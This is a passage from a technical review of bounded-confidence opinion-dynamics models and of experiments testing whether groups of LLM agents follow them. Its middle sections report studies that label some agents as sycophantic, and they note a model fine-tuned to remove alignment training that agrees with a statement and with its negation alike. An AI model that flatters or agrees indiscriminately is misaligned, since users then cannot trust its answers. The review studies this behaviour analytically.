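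Weisbuch and colleagues concluded that the number of clusters depends on the lower threshold in the short run and on the higher one in the long run. The time this change takes is proportional to the size of the group and to the ratio of narrow-minded agents (those with the lower threshold) to open-minded ones, which was 24 to 1 here. Such a group would look permanently split if an experimenter stopped it after a few rounds.

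Mixing two thresholds can produce one large cluster even when each threshold alone produces more than one. Lorenz gave 500 agents a threshold of 0.11 and another 500 a threshold of 0.22. In a uniform group, the lower threshold produces four large clusters and the higher one produces two. The mixed group formed one, plus small clusters near the ends of the scale. The low-threshold agents kept a small cluster in the centre, which high-threshold agents in the same place would have left for the large clusters on either side. The high-threshold agents then drew the others toward the centre from both sides. The average threshold in the mixed group was 0.165, about 40% below the 0.27 that a uniform group needs to form one large cluster.

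Lorenz found that when thresholds are mixed, open-minded agents can pull narrow-minded ones from one cluster to another, and even slight irregularities in the starting opinions can move the final consensus towards an end of the scale. This weakens a test from the previous section. With mixed thresholds, one agent can influence another without being influenced in return, which does not preserve the group's mean. A steady drift in the mean therefore rules out the pairwise rule with a common threshold, but not with mixed thresholds.

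According to *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics* (2014), a group stays disordered if some of its agents have thresholds close to zero. Those agents remain scattered at their starting positions, and the open-minded agents keep reacting to them. *When open mindedness hinders consensus* (2020) studied the Hegselmann-Krause model with thresholds drawn from a continuous range and found that more open-mindedness can hinder agreement.

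Very confident agents can have a similar effect even when everyone has the same threshold. Hirscher's *Overly determined agents prevent consensus in a generalized Deffuant model on Z* (2016) represents each opinion as a probability distribution over the scale and bases the distance between two agents on how little their distributions overlap. An agent that puts all its weight on a very short interval overlaps with almost nobody, so its distance from its neighbours is close to the maximum of 1. When the starting distributions include every width, no threshold below 1 leads to consensus on an infinite line. With a minimum width, the model has a critical threshold again.

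### Thresholds that shrink with experience

Weisbuch and colleagues also let agents become less open as they heard more opinions. Each agent treats the opinions it accepts as samples, keeps a running estimate v of their variance, and sets its threshold in proportion to the standard deviation:

x → αx + (1 − α)x′

v → αv + α(1 − α)(x − x′)²

d = ν√v

α is the weight the agent gives its own current opinion, and ν is a constant. When partners hold similar opinions, the last term in the second line is small and the threshold falls. One update can reduce the threshold by up to 29% if α is 0.5, but only up to 5% if α is 0.9.

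Falling thresholds can split a group that would otherwise agree. In a group of 1,000 agents with a starting threshold of 0.5, an α of 0.5 left more than ten clusters of unequal size and some isolated agents, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have produced a single cluster. With α at 0.7, most agents ended in two clusters, at 0.42 and 0.60. These are closer together than the two clusters that a fixed threshold typically produces, near 0.33 and 0.66, because the agents had begun to converge before their thresholds became too small for them to finish. When α was close to 1, the thresholds fell slowly and the results resembled those for fixed thresholds.

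The isolated agents had taken part in few successful meetings, so their thresholds were still wide, but by the time they met anyone, the others' opinions had moved too far away. Most of this disorder came from chance in who met whom. When Weisbuch and colleagues paired all the agents and updated every pair simultaneously, which removed chance differences in when agents met, the number of outliers fell only slightly.

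Experimenters who measure d only once, before any discussion, risk wrongly assuming that it stays the same in later rounds. If d shrinks quickly as agents exchange answers, a model that uses the initial value will predict agreement in groups that split.

### Random changes of opinion

In the basic model, chance affects which agents meet but not how they respond. Two classical studies added random opinion changes to the pairwise rule and reached opposite results because they used changes of different sizes.

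Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García (2009), in *Noisy continuous-opinion dynamics*, let a randomly chosen agent jump to a random point on the scale with some probability at each step. In their equation for an unlimited number of agents, the threshold at which one main group becomes two rose from 0.266 without jumps to 0.2695 when 1% of steps were jumps. When 10% were, it rose to 0.2965, which is still only about a ninth higher than without jumps. Above a critical jump rate, which is lower when d is small, the groups dissolved into a roughly even spread of opinions.

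Finite populations are less predictable than the equation. At a threshold of 0.28 with no jumps, the equation gives one large group, but almost half of the runs with 1,000 agents split into two, with opinions near 0.28 and 0.72. When Pineda and colleagues replaced 1% of steps with jumps at the same threshold, the simulations matched the equation at first but later diverged from it, ending on average with two equal peaks near 0.25 and 0.75. A finite population near the threshold can switch back and forth between one group and two.

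Jumps also prevent exact agreement. When every agent can influence every other, the variance of opinions settles at one twelfth of the jump probability. A jump probability of 1% gives a standard deviation of about 3% of the scale, and 10% gives about 9%. A stopping rule that requires identical answers might therefore never take effect, even in a group that has agreed for practical purposes.

Small random changes in opinion have the reverse effect in the long run. In *Diffusing opinions in bounded confidence processes* (2010), agents make short jumps from their current opinions, so each cluster wanders along the scale as a whole. Clusters merge when they come within reach of each other, until one large cluster remains after a very long time. A cluster wanders at a rate inversely proportional to the number of agents in it, so a cluster of five should wander 200 times as fast as a cluster of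 1,000. This makes this route to agreement far more plausible in a small group. If the jumps are too large or frequent, clusters don't form.

Long jumps also undermine the rescaling result. If agents can jump anywhere on the scale, a group that starts within a fifth of it will not stay there, so its starting spread no longer determines the outcome.

### Who can meet whom

Limiting each agent to a few random contacts has little effect on the threshold. In *An Adaptive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics on Networks*, Kan, Feng and Porter (2022) simulated 1,000 agents with an average of ten random contacts each. The outcome changed from two main clusters to one at a threshold of about 0.26, almost the same as when any agent can meet any other.

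Networks fragment more easily when agents meet only their immediate neighbours. Weisbuch and colleagues placed 841 agents on a square grid with up to four neighbours each. At a threshold of 0.3, most agents converged on opinions near 0.5, leaving a few isolated extremists. At 0.15, the grid broke into many small clusters, some with similar but not identical opinions, because agents in each patch had converged separately. Thompsky, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities*, found the same tendency on rings of 1,000 agents. At thresholds up to 0.2, rings with ten neighbours per agent had many more sizeable clusters than rings with 50 or more. From 0.3 upwards, nearly all the rings formed one main cluster.

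Meng, Van Gorder and Porter (2017), however, report in *Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks* that rings of 100 to 700 agents with two neighbours each reached consensus even at low thresholds. Agents on a long ring have the same local connections as agents on an infinite line, so this result is hard to reconcile with Lanchier's proof that such a line breaks up below a threshold of 1/2, and the proof is the better guide here.

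Agents can also change their contacts in response to opinions. In the model of Kan and colleagues, agents cut ties with contacts whose opinions differ from theirs by more than a separate tolerance, and replace them with new contacts, preferring similar ones. When the tolerance was low, the threshold needed for one main cluster rose from 0.26 to about 0.34. Agents had sorted themselves into like-minded communities before they could compromise, leaving few ties between the communities.

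Thompsky and colleagues studied a milder version, in which agents keep their contacts but the chance that they meet changes. Each pair has a weight z between 0 and 1 that determines how often it meets. The weight rises to z + γ(1 − z) after a meeting that ends in compromise and falls to δz after one that doesn't, where γ and δ are constants between 0 and 1. They proved that a pair's weight approaches 1 if the pair ends in agreement and 0 if it doesn't.

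Lowering a pair's chance of meeting again after a failed meeting had no significant effect on fragmentation when every agent could meet every other. This is probably because a pair beyond the threshold would not have influenced each other anyway, so avoiding the meeting mainly saves time, and every pair provably keeps meeting now and then. Groups of 100 or 200 agents usually settled faster than with fixed meeting chances at thresholds of 0.2 or less. They also formed fewer sizeable clusters when the step size was 0.1 than when it was 0.3 or 0.5, a difference that was absent with fixed chances. When failed meetings sharply cut a pair's weight (its relative chance of meeting), sparse networks took longer to settle, and a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers fragmented more at a threshold of 0.2 if the initial weights were low.

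In most designs for answer exchange, every agent reads every other agent's answers, so network shape matters less for AI groups than the spread of their starting answers. It matters more when a designer restricts who reads whom, especially when a program chooses each agent's readers by similarity.

### Pairs or everyone at once

Whether agents agree can depend on whether they update in pairs or all at once. For example, three agents start at 0, 0.5 and 1, and each responds only to opinions at most 0.5 away from its own. If they meet in pairs and each pair moves to its midpoint, the middle agent joins whichever outer agent it meets first. If it meets the agent at 0, both move to 0.25, which is 0.75 away from the agent at 1, so two clusters remain. If all three update together, each moving to the average of its own opinion and those within reach, the middle agent stays at 0.5 and the outer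 agents move to 0.25 and 0.75. All three are then within 0.5 of each other, so they agree on 0.5 in the next round.

Urbig and Lorenz (2004), in *Communication regimes in opinion dynamics*, used this example and then simulated 100 agents, varying how many communicated at each step from two to all 100. Larger groups mostly produced fewer clusters, but at thresholds between about 0.28 and 0.4, going from pairs to groups of three or four slightly increased the number of clusters.

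Lorenz finds that in very large groups, simultaneous updating lowers the threshold for forming one main cluster from about 0.27 to about 0.19. This is the largest effect of timing alone in these studies, and AI agents that exchange answers usually update simultaneously. But the 0.19 threshold holds only for a huge and very evenly spread population. Lorenz reports that 300 agents with a confidence bound of 0.19 never reached consensus, although a mixture of 150 agents at 0.19 and 150 at 0.11 could.

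Simultaneous updating also changes the effect of caution. Urbig and Lorenz let agents reserve a fixed share of weight for their own current opinion and divide the rest equally among all opinions within reach, including their own. Anchoring differs because it ties an agent to its starting opinion. When agents met in pairs, a larger reserved share led to fewer clusters on average. When all 100 updated together, this effect was weaker, and at high thresholds a larger share led to more clusters. With one set of starting opinions and a threshold of 0.25, the group split in two with no reserved share, united when the share was 0.3, and split again when it was 0.6.

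## Whether AI agents ignore distant answers

All the threshold results so far assume that agents ignore answers further than d from their own. Laboratory studies of people give this assumption little support. Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, asked 85 students 20 factual questions, showed them a reference answer to each and asked again. The students kept their first answer more than half the time, and those who compromised moved on average about 60% of the way to the reference answer. Their response depended on how confident they were compared with the source, and hardly at all on how far apart the two answers were. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, had earlier used an experiment with 59 people to draw an "influence map" with separate regions for keeping, compromising and adopting,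 but these regions overlapped too much in Chacoma and Zanette's data to draw such a map. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, studied matters of opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that people moved further when the other opinion was further away. Their fitted curve implies an average shift of about 10 points towards an opinion 50 points away, and about 21 points towards one 100 points away.

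### Debates about a paradox

One experiment with AI agents closely resembles the Deffuant-Weisbuch model. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), 140 agents meet in random pairs and debate the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners replace every part. The researchers chose this puzzle because it has no factual answer that could pull the models toward one opinion. Each agent holds an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) on the statement that the ship is the same or, in other runs, that it is different.

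In each meeting, one agent (the opponent) argues for its opinion. The other (the discussant) accepts, rejects or ignores the argument, and a program then moves the discussant's opinion by one point or leaves it unchanged. All the agents in a run are copies of one small open model, either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B.

Every move is one point, a sixth of the scale, so the experiment can measure how often agents move but not whether they take smaller steps towards distant peers. The researchers recorded these frequencies in acceptance matrices, which have a row for each opinion of the discussant and a column for each opinion of the opponent. If the agents followed a threshold, the cells near the diagonal, where the two opinions are similar, would hold high values and the corners farthest from it would hold zeros.

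The matrices had no such band. In a revised manuscript, Cau and colleagues plot acceptance against the opponent's opinion minus the discussant's. Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of the time when the opponent was more in favour of the statement than they were, but as little as 20% of the time when the opponent was less in favour. Llama agents showed a smaller gap between the two directions, but they also accepted more often as the difference rose. So at the same large distance, Mistral agents accepted a more favourable opinion much more often than a less favourable one.

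The agents may respond to the opponent's position on the scale rather than to its distance from their own. An opponent four points above the discussant must stand at 4 or higher, on the agreeing side of the scale, so large positive differences occur only with opponents who agree. In the first version of the paper, Cau and colleagues report that Mistral agents' acceptance rose with the opponent's opinion, whatever the discussant's own opinion. The threshold model has no term for such a preference for certain positions.

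The clearest evidence against a cutoff comes from runs in which about half the agents started at 0 and the rest at 6. With any threshold narrower than the full scale, no agent would have moved. Both models' agents quickly left the extremes, which required them to accept arguments from the opposite end of the scale.

The paper's first version described the agents as sycophantic, partly because Llama agents accepted almost any opinion at high rates. The journal version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), instead concludes that the agents show "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement". One check behind this revision is hard to interpret. In a simulation where agents always accepted, most of the population ended at "strongly disagree". But always moving the discussant one point towards the opponent treats both ends of the scale alike, so it shouldn't favour either end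 from an even start. The asymmetry in Mistral's acceptance rates is better evidence against sycophancy, though it is weaker for Llama.

### A frozen population that starts to move

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, repeated the debate with 100 agents on networks. The agents were copies of Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 3 4B, and each started at either end of the 0-to-6 scale. The researchers varied homophily, the tendency of agents to be tied to others with the same starting opinion, from 0 (as many ties as possible between the two camps) to 1 (as few as possible).

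With an even split and many ties between the camps, Llama agents moved to mild or ordinary agreement within about 20 rounds. Gemma agents hardly moved. At every level of homophily, about half were still at each end after 100 rounds. On its own, this result is what bounded confidence predicts when the gap between the camps is wider than the threshold.

Then the researchers also told each discussant how opinions were distributed among its neighbours. Gemma agents began to move, and where the camps had enough ties, many ended on the agreeing side. A discussant on the low side almost always moved towards an opponent on the high side when most of its neighbours were closer to the opponent's opinion than to its own. The camps started the same distance apart in both conditions, so a fixed threshold cannot explain both results. Gemma agents seem to have needed evidence that others supported the opposing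 view, which a pairwise rule does not take into account.

The frozen runs also provide little evidence about shorter distances. Nearly all agents were at 0 or 6, so they almost never met a peer two or three points away. Gemma might have responded to such a peer.

Llama agents' moves go against bounded confidence even without the extra information. The researchers divided the scale into a low side (0 to 3) and a high side (4 to 6). Discussants moved towards opponents from the other side far more often than towards opponents from their own. Part of this difference is automatic, because the program never moves two agents who already hold the same opinion.

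### The shape of the update curve

The experiments so far started from a few distributions. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole range of distances. Its agents hold one of 11 opinions on remote work, evenly spaced from -1 to 1. Each prompt describes in words the recipient's opinion and one of five levels of stubbornness, and shows the recipient a post written by a sender. The recipient then picks a new opinion label. The researchers tried every combination of sender, recipient and stubbornness at least ten times with each of three models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

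The chance that the recipient changed its opinion rose with distance, peaked at a distance of 0.4 to 0.6 (20% to 30% of the scale), and then declined. At the maximum distance of 2.0, the chance was 0.17 for DeepSeek, 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.08 for GPT-4.1-mini. The bounded-confidence model with any threshold below 2.0 predicts a chance of zero at that distance.

At most distances, the curve counts moves both towards and away from the sender. At a distance of 2.0, the two are at opposite ends of the scale, so the recipient can only move towards the sender. At that distance, 8% to 24% of recipients moved, so these models do respond to the most distant peer possible, though rarely.

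Even such rare responses can add up. If an agent has a 0.08 chance of moving after each message, it first moves after 12 or 13 messages on average. That move brings it closer to the other camp, which raises its chance of moving again. However, researchers running a short experiment could easily mistake weak influence for none. If each message acts independently, an agent that reads 12 of them still has a 37% chance of not having moved.

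Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1-mini, the least responsive of the three models at that distance, in a network of two communities of 20 agents, one starting at -1 and the other at 1. The variance of opinions fell, then levelled off within 100 steps. Under the bounded-confidence model with a threshold below 2.0, the variance could not have changed, because each community would have ignored the other.

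Distance may also explain less of the curve's decline than it appears to. Only agents at opposite ends of the scale can be 2.0 apart, and the prompt describes those agents as holding the strongest possible view, which may be why they resist. A fairer comparison would hold the recipient's opinion fixed and vary only the sender's. The chance of any change also fell sharply with the stubbornness label, from 0.64 at the lowest level to 0.33 at the highest for DeepSeek, from 0.78 to 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.72 to 0.37 for GPT-4.1-mini. The published curve averages over all five levels, so its height depends on which labels the experimenters chose.

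Tone can change how far a recipient moves even when the distance stays the same. In a separate test, the sender stood at 0.6 and the recipients at -0.2, -0.4 or -0.6, which is 40% to 60% of the scale away. Some recipients read a neutral post in favour of remote work, and others read the same post with an added sentence that dismissed anyone who disagreed as inattentive. The average shift towards the sender was 0.23 after the neutral post and 0.06 after the dismissive one, and the share of recipients who moved towards the sender fell from 53% to 27%. Since the average gap was 1.0, the added sentence cut the realized weight from about a quarter to about a sixteenth. Classical models cannot reproduce this difference because they ignore wording.

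### Distance inside a larger group

Probine and colleagues looked for an effect of distance in whole discussions instead of single exchanges. One component of their fitted models weights each peer in proportion to e^(−γ × distance), with opinions on a scale from -1 to 1. At γ = 0 distance doesn't matter, and at very high γ all but the nearest peers have negligible weight. Adding this component changed the prediction error by a few percent at most, and didn't change it measurably once the model included a pull towards a fixed opinion.

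The fitted values of γ vary widely. For Gemma 3 on climate change, γ was 1.41, so a peer half the scale away would get about a quarter of the weight of one with the same opinion. On gun control, the same model's γ was 0.34, and such a peer would get 71% of the weight. For Llama 3.1, γ was zero on both topics. But the error hardly changed when the researchers varied γ over its full range, so the data are not strong evidence for any of these values.

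This is weaker evidence against bounded confidence than it seems. Peers accounted for only 0.4% to 17% of an agent's next opinion in the fitted models, and when peers matter so little, it is hard to tell which of them matter most. The formula also rescales the weights so that an agent's peers always have the same total influence. Distance can shift influence from one peer to another, but an agent whose peers are all distant responds to them as strongly as it would to near ones. None of the fitted models has agents ignore every peer beyond d.

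In support of a threshold, Probine and colleagues also cite Ju and colleagues (2024), who found that the Hegselmann-Krause model describes single-step changes in networks of language models well. The model could fit well over one step even if influence declines gradually with distance, because a threshold placed near the middle of a falling curve captures much of its shape. A good fit therefore would not show that influence beyond the threshold is zero.

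### One peer and several peers

If a threshold doesn't describe the agents, a simpler measurement might still be enough to predict what their groups do. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) proposes one number per model, the coupling gain. The experimenter gives an agent an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, tells it a neighbour's opinion and records its revised answer, then repeats this with other neighbour opinions. The coupling gain is the slope of the line that best fits the revised answers when they are plotted against the neighbour's opinions. A gain of 0 means the agent ignores its neighbour, and a gain of 1 means it copies the neighbour. With a gain of 0.25, the agent's answer rises by 5 points when the neighbour's opinion is 20 points higher.

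Unlike the realized weight, the slope doesn't count constant drift as influence. An agent that drifts by the same amount whatever its neighbour says shifts the whole line up or down without changing its steepness. However, a single slope averages over all distances, so it could hide a cutoff. Yang's measurements with five neighbours suggest that there was no cutoff, at least for the two most stubborn models. A straight line explained at least 92% of the variation in their answers, and it would fit badly if the models returned to their own opinions beyond some distance.

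Yang measured the gain for five leading models of mid-2026, 20 times each, and the uncertainty was far smaller than the differences between models. Rewording the prompt did not change the gain. Attributing the number to an impersonal source instead of a neighbour made little difference, with DeepSeek's gain moving only from 0.47 to 0.50. The agents apparently treat a peer's answer like any other evidence.

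All five values lie between 0 and 0.5, the range that the Deffuant-Weisbuch model allows for the step size. Yang tested groups of six agents that exchanged written arguments for four rounds, and found that groups with higher gain mostly converged more slowly, whereas a modeller might expect them to converge faster.

| Model | Coupling gain, one neighbour | Pull of a group's written arguments | Group of six |
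|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 | stayed apart |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | stayed apart |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | stayed apart |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | converged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | converged |

The two groups that converged ended with average spreads of 3.0 points (Claude) and 4.6 points (GPT). The other three ended between 59 and 76 points apart, more than half the scale. The third column explains this difference better than the second. Yang measured it by showing a single agent the written arguments of a group whose opinions centred on a different position, then recording how strongly the agent's opinion moved toward that position.

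This group pull also separated the two sets of models in larger groups, from uneven starting opinions and on sparse networks. On a ring where each agent had two neighbours, the Claude and GPT groups still had spreads of about 35 points after four rounds, while the other groups had spreads of 64 to 72. Yang then added 11 open models, and across all 16, a stronger group pull went with a smaller final spread (r = -0.70, 95% interval -0.87 to -0.48), accounting for about half the variation between models. Mixtral 8x22B was a clear exception, because its agents responded strongly to a group in the test but stayed apart in the discussion.

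Agents that barely respond to a group whose answer is some distance from their own may have a narrow threshold, in the terms of the bounded-confidence model, or they may not respond to any group, near or far. Telling which is true would require measuring how strongly a group pulls their answers at several distances.

### Can adding up influences reverse the order?

Yang draws a larger conclusion from the mismatch between one peer and several. Call a model additive if an agent's new opinion depends on its peers only through a weighted sum,

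S = Σⱼ wⱼ κ(xⱼ)

where wⱼ is the weight on peer j, and κ converts that peer's opinion into a signal. The higher S is, the higher the agent's new opinion. DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen agents work this way.

Suppose agent A closes 40% of the gap to a single peer and agent B closes 15%. If five peers with the same opinion replace that peer, agents that average their peers' opinions move as far as before, while agents that add up their peers' influences move further. As long as A and B combine their peers in the same way, B can't move further than A. An additive model therefore can't produce a population in which the agents most responsive to one peer are the least responsive to several.

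With a threshold, the agent that responds more to one peer still responds at least as much to five, because five peers at one position are either all within d of the agent or all beyond it. Yang's formal proof does not quite cover this case, although it lists bounded confidence among the additive models. The proof assumes that the signal κ never falls as a peer's opinion rises. With a threshold, κ falls when a peer's opinion rises out of range, because that peer then loses all influence.

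The conclusion also requires the peers to be at the same distance in both tests. Suppose A has a step size of 0.43 and a threshold of 20 points, and B has a step size of 0.15 and a threshold of 60. A responds more than B to one peer 10 points away, but only B responds to five peers 40 points away. Bounded confidence can therefore reverse which of them responds more, without any special treatment of groups.

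The reversal is uncertain. Across the 15 models for which Yang has both measurements, the rank correlation between coupling gain and group pull is -0.48 (p = 0.07). If the two measurements were unrelated, about 7 in 100 random pairings would give a correlation at least this strong. The correlation stays negative whichever model Yang leaves out, but Yang calls the result suggestive and asks for more models.

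In the two tests, the single neighbour gives a number while the group gives written arguments, and this difference in format accounts for some of the reversal. When a single neighbour argued in words, GPT-5.5's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27, so GPT-5.5 was already ahead without a group. When all five neighbours gave numbers, the gain roughly tripled for the most stubborn models, which is consistent with an additive rule. DeepSeek's drop from 0.27 with one written argument to about 0.01 with a group of them remains hard to explain. Yang suggests that agents respond to a group only when its members agree with one another. Gemma's behaviour in the network debates fits this suggestion, since whether it moved or froze depended on whether its neighbourhood was supportive.

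### Do agents move away from their opponents?

Backfire occurs when an agent moves away from a peer it disagrees with. It would be a more serious failure for the classical models than a missing cutoff, because it could push a group's opinions beyond their starting range. The evidence on backfire appears to conflict.

| Study | Agents | What the agent faces | What counts as moving away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
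| Yang | Five leading models of 2026 | A hostile neighbour, on a scale from 0 to 100 | A negative response for the model as a whole | None in any model |
| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | Three smaller or older models | One post, with labels for opinion and stubbornness, on a scale from -1 to 1 | Each single move further to the agent's own side | 27% to 40% of opposite-side messages |
| Cau and colleagues | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | A debate, on a scale from 0 to 6 | Each rejection of an argument | More common when the opponent is less agreeable |

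Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different measures. The average shift can be towards the sender even when many agents move away. In the tone experiment, only 27% of recipients moved towards the sender after the aggressive post, yet the average shift was still slightly in the sender's direction. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues could therefore count many moves away in conditions where Yang's measure would show no backfire.

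Opposition does not explain all of those moves, either. Recipients also became more extreme after a message from their own side that was more moderate than their own view, in 18% of cases for DeepSeek, 23% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini. After opposite-side messages, the figures were 27%, 40% and 31%. If the same-side rate is a fair baseline, opposition accounts for at most 9, 17 and 9 percentage points.

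The published percentages may overstate the backfire effect. Agents at -1 or 1 cannot become more extreme, and in a complete grid of opinions they make up 40% of the recipients in the same-side comparison but only 20% in the opposite-side one. If the published percentages include these agents, removing them raises the same-side rates to about 30%, 38% and 37% and the opposite-side rates to about 34%, 50% and 39%. The differences would then shrink to roughly 4, 12 and 2 points, and only GPT-4o-mini would show a sizable backfire effect.

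The program's rules help create the one-sided backfire that Cau and colleagues describe in the debates about the ship. The algorithm in their 2026 follow-up moves a discussant one point away from its opponent whenever the discussant's reply contains the word "reject". But a person who rejects an argument usually keeps the same opinion, and an agent asked to restate its position might too. The backfire is therefore firm evidence that agents reject disagreeable arguments more often, but not that those arguments make them more extreme.

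Net backfire also appears rare in other measurements. In two-agent discussions, *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* found that the distance between the agents shrank for every model except Grok, where it stayed about the same. Takács and colleagues found no backfire in people, even when they led participants to dislike the source. Some participants did move away, but they were mainly people who already almost agreed with the source and had little room to move closer. However, Yang measured a group pull of -0.10 for Llama 3.1 70B, which means that its opinion shifted slightly away from the group's. Yang classes it with the models that resist influence, and a value this small could be noise.

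Groups of agents behaved differently in the two main studies. When Yang started two communities at low and high opinions, the gap between them shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size for all five models, unless the prompt told the agents to favour views like their own. In the main simulations by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, 100 agents with opinions spread around the middle of the scale moved outwards, ending at an average distance from neutral of 0.80, where 1 is the maximum. But agents that started at the ends of the scale, -1 and 1, moved inwards. Backfire, in which agents move away from opposing views, would explain only the outward movement. A tendency to choose fairly strong opinion labels, whatever the agents had just read, would explain both.

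## The pull towards the model's own answer

A language model's prior answer is the one it gives when it has not been assigned an opinion or shown other agents' replies. An agent whose prompt assigns it a different opinion may drift back towards its prior answer round after round, whatever its peers write. The Deffuant-Weisbuch model has no term for this pull.

### How a shared pull reunites clusters

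Suppose that in every round each agent closes a fraction λ of the distance between its opinion x and a prior answer p. Without any exchange, its opinion changes as

x(t+1) = x(t) + λ(p − x(t))

Write the same equation for another agent with opinion y and subtract. The prior answer cancels:

x(t+1) − y(t+1) = (1 − λ)(x(t) − y(t))

If the agents share the same p, every gap in the group therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − λ in each round, whatever the value of p. For example, with d = 0.2 and λ = 0.2, two clusters 0.6 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 would stay apart forever under the pairwise rule alone. With the pull, the gap falls to 0.48, 0.38, 0.31, 0.25 and then 0.197, which is below d, so the clusters can influence each other after five rounds. Meetings inside each cluster don't change this calculation, because the pairwise rule preserves each cluster's mean.

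A gap g falls within the threshold d after ln(g/d) / −ln(1 − λ) rounds, rounded up. Halving d to 0.1 delays contact from the fifth round to the ninth but doesn't prevent it. The threshold then affects how long a split lasts, so a forecast has to specify the number of rounds. An operator who stops this exchange after three rounds would still find two clusters.

Modellers of human opinion studied the same force under another name. Hegselmann and Krause added "truth seekers" to their model in 2006, and *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (2017) gives the rule as

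xᵢ(t+1) = αᵢA + (1 − αᵢ) × (average of the opinions within agent i's threshold)

A is the truth and αᵢ is the strength of agent i's attraction to it. If every αᵢ is above zero, all agents converge to A, however small the threshold. An average of opinions cannot lie further from A than the most distant agent does, so each round multiplies the largest distance from A by at most 1 − α, where α is the smallest αᵢ. *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) proves the harder result that agents with αᵢ above zero still converge to A when other agents have αᵢ = 0. Neither argument requires A to be true, so a false prior answer would attract the agents just as well.

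### What anchoring leaves of the gap

Anchoring works against the pull. Suppose that each agent also returns a fraction a of the way to its starting opinion in every round:

x(t+1) = x(t) + λ(p − x(t)) + a(x(0) − x(t))

The agent comes to rest where the two forces balance:

x* = (λp + a x(0)) / (λ + a)

Subtracting the resting points of two agents removes p again:

lasting gap = a/(a + λ) × starting gap

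With a = 0.04 and λ = 0.2, the ratio is 0.04/0.24, or one sixth. Clusters that start 0.6 apart move towards a gap of 0.1 and come within a threshold of 0.2 in the sixth round. Even agents at opposite ends of the scale would end only 0.17 apart. At this ratio, two clusters can stay more than one threshold apart permanently only if they start more than six thresholds apart.

Stronger anchoring makes the threshold important again. If a equals λ, half of every initial gap remains, so clusters that start 0.6 apart stop at 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2 keeps them separate. A pull that weakens over time can also keep clusters apart. If λ starts at 0.2 and halves every round, a gap of 0.6 never falls below about 0.39, even without anchoring. An experimenter therefore has to measure how strong the pull is, how long it lasts and how much anchoring opposes it.

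### Two agents and one resting point

The pull is simplest to look for in a conversation between two agents. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds. The topics ranged from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, one of six, and started with assigned opinions between -2 (strongly disagree) and 2 (strongly agree). After each round, the researchers asked both agents for their opinions and kept this question out of the agents' memory so it couldn't affect the discussion. They also asked each model for its prior answer.

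Pairs typically moved towards a resting point that depended on the topic, and usually made most of the move in the first round. Agents further from the resting point moved further, as a constant λ would predict. This point was often close to the prior answer. It was near the scientific consensus where one existed, and closer to neutral for matters of taste.

Brockers and colleagues then fitted a formula that adds up several influences on each shift. One term pulls an agent towards its partner, and another pulls it towards a fixed point for the topic. Two more terms represent a tendency to agree with any statement and a reaction to the first speaker's opening opinion. In all six models, the pull towards the topic's fixed point explained more of the movement on its own than any other term did. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the partner's estimated effect tended to be larger than the topic's.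 But these two models moved the least, so the partner's larger share partly reflects a weak pull towards the fixed point rather than a strong response to the partner.

Agents can settle on a shared answer that differs from the model's prior answer. Agents running on DolphinMixtral, a model fine-tuned to remove its alignment training, drifted towards agreement with the statement that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky and also with its negation. An experimenter who used only one wording would have mistaken this habit of agreeing for an opinion about the composers.

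Further training gives better evidence that the resting point comes from what a model has learned. The researchers trained five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement. The resting points moved towards the opinions in the training messages. Only the version that was trained on strongly disagreeing messages, and started with that opinion, had a resting point on the disagreeing side. Instructions alone did not move the resting point to that side in any of the other models.

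Most of the fitted effects faded within a few rounds, so a strong pull at the start of a discussion might still leave distant clusters apart. The formula also has no tolerance threshold; Brockers and colleagues leave that to future work. Their results establish a pull but don't rule out a threshold as well.

### When the starting opinions stop mattering

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents for 80 rounds. Each agent started out in favour of, neutral on or against one of eight topics, such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work. It then read its neighbours' messages and wrote a new one. Another language model scored the messages, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

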